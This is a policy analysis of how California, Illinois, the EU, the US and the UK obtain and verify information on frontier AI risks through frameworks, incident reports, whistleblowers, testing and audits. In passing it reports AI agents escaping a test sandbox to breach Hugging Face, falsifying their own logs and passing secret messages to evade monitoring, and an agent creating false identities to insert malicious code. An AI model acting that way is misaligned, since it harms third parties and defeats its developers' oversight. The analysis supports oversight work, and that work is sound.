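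California could close much of the gap by letting a weaker framework take effect only some weeks after the company publishes it. Employees, journalists and the attorney general could then object before the company acted on it. Anthropic already promises to publish changes to its voluntary policy no later than the day they take effect.

### Promises to the attorneys general

OpenAI has also made commitments that it cannot change on its own. Because a nonprofit controlled the company and state attorneys general supervise charitable assets, OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object to its October 2025 restructuring. In return, it agreed to several conditions. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits. The foundation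 board's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards or stop a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before significant changes to its governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later told Reuters that the state had informed OpenAI of its "ongoing interest" in the safety of the company's products (The Standard). These conditions are stronger than a voluntary policy because an outside official is a party to them. But they protect only the committee's powers, so OpenAI would probably not break the agreement if the committee allowed a dangerous release after an honest review. The states also could not easily obtain similar terms from Anthropic or Google, which have never needed approval to restructure a charity's control of the business.

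### Signing the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, a signatory must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept and must not proceed with a model that exceeds it. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework and sends any update within five business days. Californians may wait 30 days for an update and then receive a redacted version. Signing is voluntary, but a company that withdrew would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act. When a company signs, the Commission gains a more detailed standard to use in an investigation.

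The Code has also made it harder for companies to drop a risk from their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. A year later, OpenAI listed "harmful manipulation" among the risks covered by its Frontier Governance Framework. It probably did so because the Code requires signatories to assess manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out of its definition of catastrophic risk.

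### How well companies keep voluntary promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) divided these commitments into specific indicators and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

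A zero means that outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept its promise. It does not prove that the company's security is poor, since the company may have good reasons to keep the details secret. Disclosure also raises scores, so a company can outscore another with the same practices by disclosing more.

The AI Safety Index grades practices more broadly. For the Winter 2025 edition, a panel of experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on preparing for AI that could escape human control. Some of the evidence comes from a survey in which the Future of Life Institute (2025), the nonprofit behind the index, asks companies about such things as their whistleblowing policies. The grades reflect what the experts think of a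 company's practices, not whether it kept its promises, so a company could improve its grade while breaking a promise, or keep every promise and still get a D because it promised so little.

### Should companies write their own rules?

The best argument for letting developers write their own safety rules is that they know the most about their models and can revise those rules faster than a legislature could. Anthropic found that specifying exact controls for future models was "overly rigid", and a statute that fixed such a list in 2023 might now require obsolete tests. Anthropic also says that its voluntary policy led it to develop better classifiers against weapons misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Amodei says competition for recruits can help spread safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of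 Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice.

But most of these successes came when safeguards were affordable. Anthropic says it put the earlier protections in place "at reasonable costs" and that this may not remain true at higher levels. A company is most tempted to rewrite its rules when following them becomes expensive, which may also be when its models are most dangerous. Anthropic replaced its old commitment on the grounds that a company would lose too much by stopping alone while others continue. That argument also supports a rule that binds all of them. Anthropic seems to agree, since its policy says the best approach is probably for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and Amodei has called for legislation.

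Enforcing self-written rules also gives companies a reason to write vague ones, because it is much easier to show that a developer missed a named test than that it failed to use "appropriate safeguards". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer structure of the framework's 2025 revision but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it said little about how certain the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

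According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, the choices California still has to make include what detail frameworks should contain. The state could let developers choose their own tests but require them to state in their frameworks which tests they will run, by when, what result would stop a release and who can waive that result. This would give the attorney general something definite to check.

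## Obtaining information: published reports, incident reports and whistleblowers

An attorney general can enforce a safety framework only after someone finds out that the company broke it. California's SB 53 creates several ways to find out, and the EU separately requires companies to report serious incidents.

| What the developer or employee sends | Recipient | Deadline | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
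| Transparency report (California) | The public | By the time the developer deploys the model | Anyone |
| Summary of risk assessments on internal use (California) | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Staff with a specific need to know |
| Critical safety incident report (California) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | The agency, and any officials it shares the report with |
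| Warning of an imminent risk to life (California) | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery | That authority |
| Employee's report (California) | Attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues | None | The recipient, and any officials the state shares it with |
| Serious incident report (EU) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Those authorities |

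### What California counts as catastrophic

Most of the California channels depend on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
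- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information available elsewhere in much the same form. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data can count, but a fall in a company's share price cannot.

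The words "single incident" exclude large losses spread across separate incidents. If a model helped a thousand criminals steal $2 million each in unrelated frauds, the losses would total $2 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the threshold.

### Reports that anyone can read

A large developer's transparency report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the new model, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else the company did to follow its framework. The statute does not set a minimum level of detail. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Companies may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published. They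 must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator with a subpoena could still obtain it.

People outside government can use these reports most practically by comparing them with the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this in September 2026 and said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the commitment is in OpenAI's statutory framework, the company would have difficulty answering the accusation, because it either left completed assessments out of its transparency report or broke the framework by never carrying them out. The group needed no inside information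 to make the complaint, though only the attorney general can take it to court.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

The transparency report comes too late for a model that a company has been using internally for months. Summaries of internal-use risk assessments are meant to fill this gap. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the confidential portal where developers submit them.

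Three months is only the default interval between summaries. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the agency in writing, and the statute doesn't require the agency to approve it. Even on the default schedule, Anthropic or OpenAI might start using a new model internally and replace it with a better one before the next summary is due.

The state also has limited freedom to use what it receives. The agency must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain the internal-use summaries through records requests. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries. If a company privately told the state that a model was dangerous and publicly said that it was safe, the attorney general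 might need a subpoena to compare the two statements. A small amendment letting the agency share the summaries with the attorney general would make the ban on false statements easier to enforce.

### Reporting a critical safety incident

The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. **Weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
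2. **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behavior during an evaluation designed to elicit such deception does not count.

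Only the last kind can occur without harm to people or property. If a foreign government steals a frontier model's weights, the theft is not by itself a critical safety incident, even though the government could then run the model without safeguards.

The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services. Both periods start at discovery, so a company with poor monitoring can fail to notice an incident for months and still meet the deadline.

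The report can be very short. The state's reporting mechanism must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The statute doesn't require logs or a plan to prevent a recurrence, but the developer may amend its report as it learns more.

Members of the public can also report incidents. If an AI agent damages a company's systems, the company can report it without waiting for the developer to do so. However, the agency must review reports from developers, while it "may" review reports from the public.

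The public cannot request any of these reports. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the legislators and governor who receive them may get redacted copies. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. Because so few companies build frontier models, the annual report may contain little information. If the state reviewed two incidents in a year, it could hardly describe either in useful detail without revealing the company.

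California could also stop receiving some reports. SB 53 lets the agency designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the designated standard satisfies California's incident-reporting rules, even if the federal rules do not require it to report to California.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that no US jurisdiction mandated incident reporting as of July 2025. New York and Illinois now have reporting requirements, as California does, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident (FoxxeLabs, *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*), a fifth of the time California allows. Once New York's law takes effect in January 2027, a developer covered by both states' laws will have to meet the shorter deadline for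 any incident that both cover.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing how well several of its models could hack, with the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks switched off. AI agents running on the models left the research environment meant to contain them and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

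California later alleged in a lawsuit that about 700 agents took part in the breach over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. It announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 (Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, 2026).

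Assuming that at least one of the models was above California's compute threshold, did OpenAI have to report this to the state?

No account of the attack describes a death or injury, so it does not count as a weights incident or a loss-of-control incident, even though OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents.

Catastrophic harm is also easy to rule out, because the damage was far too small. The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk quite well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Unauthorized access to five datasets is serious for the customers concerned, but nothing suggests that it caused anything close to $1 billion in damage.

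The law's provision on deception comes much closer to applying. Mission Local reports that METR's investigation found agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying logs looks like an attempt to deceive the developer's monitoring. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. That is narrower than KQED's report that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED itself says the models "were not told to leave the building", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

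The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. One could argue that it did, because agents that can hide their activity and break into a technology company could do far more damage to, say, a hospital network or a power company. OpenAI could answer that these agents were trying to get test answers, did limited damage and gave no sign of seeking anything worse. I would not expect a court to find this easy to decide, and the statute gives no guidance on how large an increase must be to count as material.

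Jonathan Snow, who heads the homeland security division at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The agency later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI developer. Snow was right about the categories that require injury or catastrophic harm, but he should have addressed the deception category more fully. Legislators seem less certain. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents were reportable. She has introduced a bill that would require companies to report loss-of-control incidents. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has now asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks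 California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The developer first decides whether it must report an incident. If it decides that it need not, the state receives no report and has no decision to review. Requiring developers to record these decisions in writing would at least give investigators a document to request.

Even if the incident had been reportable, the public would have learned nothing from the report. OpenAI's reporting deadline would probably have fallen in early August, about two weeks after it published its own account. Voluntary disclosure was faster and more open in this case, but OpenAI decided what to include.

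### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

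The threshold is much lower than California's. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

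One death is enough for an incident to qualify, and property damage has no fixed minimum. But the law firm also notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined, and companies have complained that they cannot build a reporting process around them.

The Act's only deadline for reporting incidents is "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives signatories more precise deadlines, which run from when they become aware of their model's involvement in an incident.

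| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Hugging Face attack fits best in the five-day category.

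Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a corporate blog post". He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. However, OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) confirms. Members of parliament and the public may still have had only the blog post, since the Act does not require the AI Office to publish what it receives.

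It is also uncertain how far the duty extends to incidents during testing. The Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out that the reporting duty is also tied to market access. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased internal research model. But another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, and DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI therefore had reporting duties. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) also concludes that the incident was reportable but warns that future ones may not be. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident, although the danger to Hugging Face would have been the same.

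OpenAI seems to have been more reluctant to report its other incidents. Independent security researchers revealed in September that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, the incident may not have been serious enough to report.

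Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Euractiv reported on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported it to the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it had, so OpenAI may have filed late. Outside researchers discovered that incident too. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU's handling of these cases as the first test of its new enforcement powers.

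### Twenty-seven incidents or more than eighty

California learned more by investigating than it had from any report. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures are correct, more than 50 remained undisclosed.

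The numbers do not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. An agent that briefly reaches a website it should not have visited and an agent that breaks into another company might each count as one loss of control. OpenAI may have published the worst cases and left out trivial ones. However, the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company refused to give investigators detailed information about the full set, so the state could not check whether it did. The complaint describes the company's response to the state's subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

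OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behavior, PYMNTS reports. This is true, and the lack of a standard makes comparisons between companies unreliable. By July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic among frontier developers had disclosed containment failures, but KQED cautions that the others may not have revealed theirs. A company that counts its failures carefully and publishes the total will look worse than one that does neither. In September, OpenAI announced its own framework for faster reporting, but a common legal definition would be fairer to the companies that disclose the most.

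The best argument for a high reporting threshold is that a small state agency could not usefully read a report on every misbehaving agent. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that one of the main choices California has to make is how to sort incident information, but they also conclude that the state must ensure it hears enough about serious incidents. Developers could keep the agency informed without overwhelming it by sending a monthly list of every loss of control, with a line or two on each, and full reports only on those that affected somebody outside the company. With such a list, the state would have known about the 80 incidents without issuing a subpoena.

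### Employees who report dangers

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who disclose certain information, and from using contracts or policies to prevent those disclosures.

A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The belief does not have to turn out to be correct.

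The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, so an employee who reports a danger to the attorney general and sees nothing happen has no protection under these provisions for going to the press.

An OpenAI engineer who noticed the unauthorized network traffic in May would probably have been a covered employee if their job was to manage security risks from the models. An engineer who maintained computing equipment probably would not have been, even if they had seen the same traffic. California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported what they reasonably believed to be a violation of the law, but it is harder to apply to a danger that breaks no law. A contractor might have even less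 protection, since SB 53 refers only to employees.

Critics raised this problem before the law took effect. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The objection to narrow eligibility is convincing because people outside the safety team often see problems first, and some will not know whether the law covers them until a court decides.

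The protection is fairly strong for those it does cover. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, only has to show that a protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. An employee who wins may also recover attorney's fees.

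Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for disclosures and give the employee who makes one monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share the disclosures with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, so directors who receive them cannot later claim they were not told. Officers and directors whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing are excluded.

The EU's AI Office runs a confidential tool through which people who work with AI developers can report possible violations. Yicai lists two other channels, one for complaints from the public and one for companies that build products on somebody else's model. The AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go public. It would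 protect the equipment engineer and the contractor much better than California's rules do. But most frontier developers' staff work in the United States, where an employee who lost their job after using the EU tool might find European protection difficult to enforce.

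## Checking a developer's claims: government testing, outside evaluators and auditors

Almost everything in a system card, incident report or risk summary is the developer's own account. Outsiders can check that account with an evaluation or an audit. An evaluation tests what a model can do, for example by asking it to break into a practice computer network. An audit examines whether the company did what it said it would, such as running that test before release and acting on the result. Audit results don't show how dangerous a model is, so a company with a dangerous model could pass by following a weak framework to the letter.

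| | Evaluation | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, preferably with its safeguards off as well as on | Internal records, staff and unredacted documents |
| Scope | Particular abilities or safeguards | Particular legal duties or company promises |
| Time allowed | Often days or weeks, shortly before release | Long enough to review a past period, such as a year |
| Right to publish | Depends on the agreement with the developer | Depends on the contract or a statute |
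| Who pays | A government, a charity or the developer | Usually the developer |

An evaluator who can use only the public version of a model may see it refuse to write a computer virus, but can't tell whether the model is unable to write one or its safeguards prevented it. An auditor who sees only published documents can't find out whether staff followed them. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report was somewhere between an evaluation and an audit, since METR used confidential company data to judge Anthropic's conclusions about its own models.

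### The US testing agreements

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, has agreements with five companies. It announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda of understanding.

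CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and experts from other agencies may take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which helps when the correct answers to a test are secret, as on nuclear weapons. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST does not name those models, report the findings or mention any right to publish them. It also describes no way for a state attorney general to see the results, which could help prove that a developer's public statement was false.

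In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalized a testing framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that basic points remained unclear, including which models it covers and who may read it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether a company has followed it.

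Formally, then, a developer can refuse a test, and a bad result has no automatic consequence. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements". But the government has other ways to apply pressure. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, claiming that users could get around their safeguards. It lifted the controls after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered officials more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may feel less free to refuse. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

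### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. In July 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the institute had pre-release access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). Microsoft has agreed to testing by both the institute and CAISI (ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*). No statute requires any of this, and the institute refers to "voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

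This access can depend on the US government. In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to the institute, which had tested earlier Anthropic models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the UK until US officials had tested them. An official said the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic faced no penalty in Britain because it had broken no British rule.

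On October 12 the UK government announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models but cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying Britain was "reliant on someone else's technology" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Narayan has not ruled out making tests compulsory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not easily force a US company to hand over a model that the US government wanted to keep in the US.

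The AI Security Institute publishes some findings that reflect badly on developers' models. On September 28 it reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission more often than the company's earlier models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Publishing the finding may embarrass OpenAI and alert its customers, but the institute, unlike the EU's AI Office, has no power to order a fix.

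### What 122 test runs found

The institute's tests in July 2026 illustrate what outside evaluators can discover and the risks they take. Between July 25 and 28, it put agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through 122 cybersecurity test runs, eWeek reports. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do.

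The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs, about 8% of the total runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false online identities and tried to persuade one of them to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm from any of the runs.

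These figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would misbehave, because customers normally use the models with the classifiers on. They also do not prove that Mythos is about eight times worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, because that depends on how many runs each model had, and one bad run can contain several unsanctioned actions. The open-source case is the strongest evidence, since it shows that at least one agent could plan and carry out a deception that nobody had asked for.

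The institute was not looking for this behavior when it ran what it calls a routine cyber evaluation. It noticed the behavior because it had wide access and could examine what the agents did. A narrower test that recorded only whether each agent completed its task might have missed it. But this wide access also put real people within the agents' reach. On October 1 the institute published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

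### What SB 53 and Illinois require

SB 53 does not require a developer to allow outside testing or audits. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards, and must disclose in its transparency reports the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company could report that it used none, and would break the law only if that were untrue or if its framework promised outside testing.

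The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Latham & Watkins, California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the developer's internal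 controls. The report also names the people who worked on the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest, and describes the methods and the information reviewed.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get a redacted copy. They may ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact it then too. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain the full text, perhaps with a subpoena.

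The audit tests compliance with only one section of the Act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting is in a different section. An auditor must check whether the developer followed its framework's procedure for identifying and responding to incidents, but does not have to check whether the developer told the state about every incident it had to report. If a dispute like the one over OpenAI's 80 losses of control arose in Illinois, an auditor could leave out the central question.

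The Act also does not expressly give the auditor access to the model. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes the model, but company records would be enough for most of the report. The auditor may therefore confirm that a company ran its promised weapons test without anyone outside the company checking whether the test was sound.

### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them.

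| | Illinois law | California's AB 1405 | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Main task for the state | Receive redacted audit reports | Open a register of auditors by January 1, 2029 | Set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating expert auditors |
| Rule on fees | May not depend on the result | Reasonable pay is allowed | Market rates, which may not depend on the result |
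| Who receives the audit report? | The developer, then the state and the public in redacted form | The audited company | The law does not specify |

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must register first, starting January 1, 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A laboratory that only tests whether a model can help build a weapon probably doesn't need to register, because it isn't assessing those controls, processes or systems.

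Registration does little to test an auditor's quality. An auditor has to supply its contact details, accreditations, the standards it uses and the basis for any claims it makes about its accuracy, but it does not have to pass an examination. The state must say on its website that registration is not an endorsement. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general, after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

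The independence rules are more useful. Auditors may not review their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's incident procedure could not later audit it. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped this, so an auditor can apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

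SB 813 creates a more selective category of auditor, the independent verification organization. The state will designate organizations that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and it must consider their technical staff, their conflicts of interest and whether the companies they assess control them (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). The state must also have procedures for suspending them, for example after a cybersecurity lapse.

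The first version of SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify models and given developers of certified models a presumption in their favor when injured people sued, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed both provisions before the bill passed. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognized standard is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. This is an improvement because, under the first version, developers would have been paying for their own legal protection.

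The other change, dropping the plan for the state to write standards for assessing models, is harder to defend. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later draft would have created a state commission to write them, with a minimum level for legal compliance and a higher one for best practice. The final law makes the state consider existing standards when it decides who is a good auditor, but does not make it write any for assessing models. The governor has since proposed placing auditors inside the companies.

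### Spotting a weak audit

An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result, because the developer can hire another auditor next year. Readers can check the report for other work the auditor does for the developer and for how often the developer has changed auditors. If a firm earns most of its income from one developer and repeatedly reports no material deviations, its findings deserve suspicion. Illinois requires the auditor to disclose conflicts of interest but not the size of its fee. A state could reduce the problem by assigning auditors and charging developers for the cost.

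Staying independent is also hard in a small field. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the list of contributors from Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. These moves aren't improper, but an auditor who hopes to make a similar one may hesitate to write a damning report.

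Narrow scope is easier to spot. The reader can compare the auditor's stated scope with the company's framework and mark every promise that the auditor did not examine. Scope can also be too narrow because the evaluator tested only one product built on a model. RUSI (2026), a British defense think tank, distinguishes a model from a system, which combines the model with safety filters, data and a user interface. One model can be part of many systems with different risks, so a report that covers only a chatbot's answers provides little evidence about an agent that has the same model, passwords and internet access.

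The dates in a report may show that the testing window was too short. If an evaluator has five days with an early version of a model, and the developer then trains it for another month before release, the report might accurately describe a version that customers never use. A useful report gives the exact version tested, the days of access and the release date, and describes what the evaluator would have done with more time. Illinois requires a description of the audit's methods but not of its length.

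Without an agreed standard, audit requirements tend to be worded loosely. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", while California's AB 1405 requires widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company that missed a test had "substantially complied". If a report uses such a phrase without naming the standard or defining what would have counted as failure, readers cannot compare it with a report on another company.

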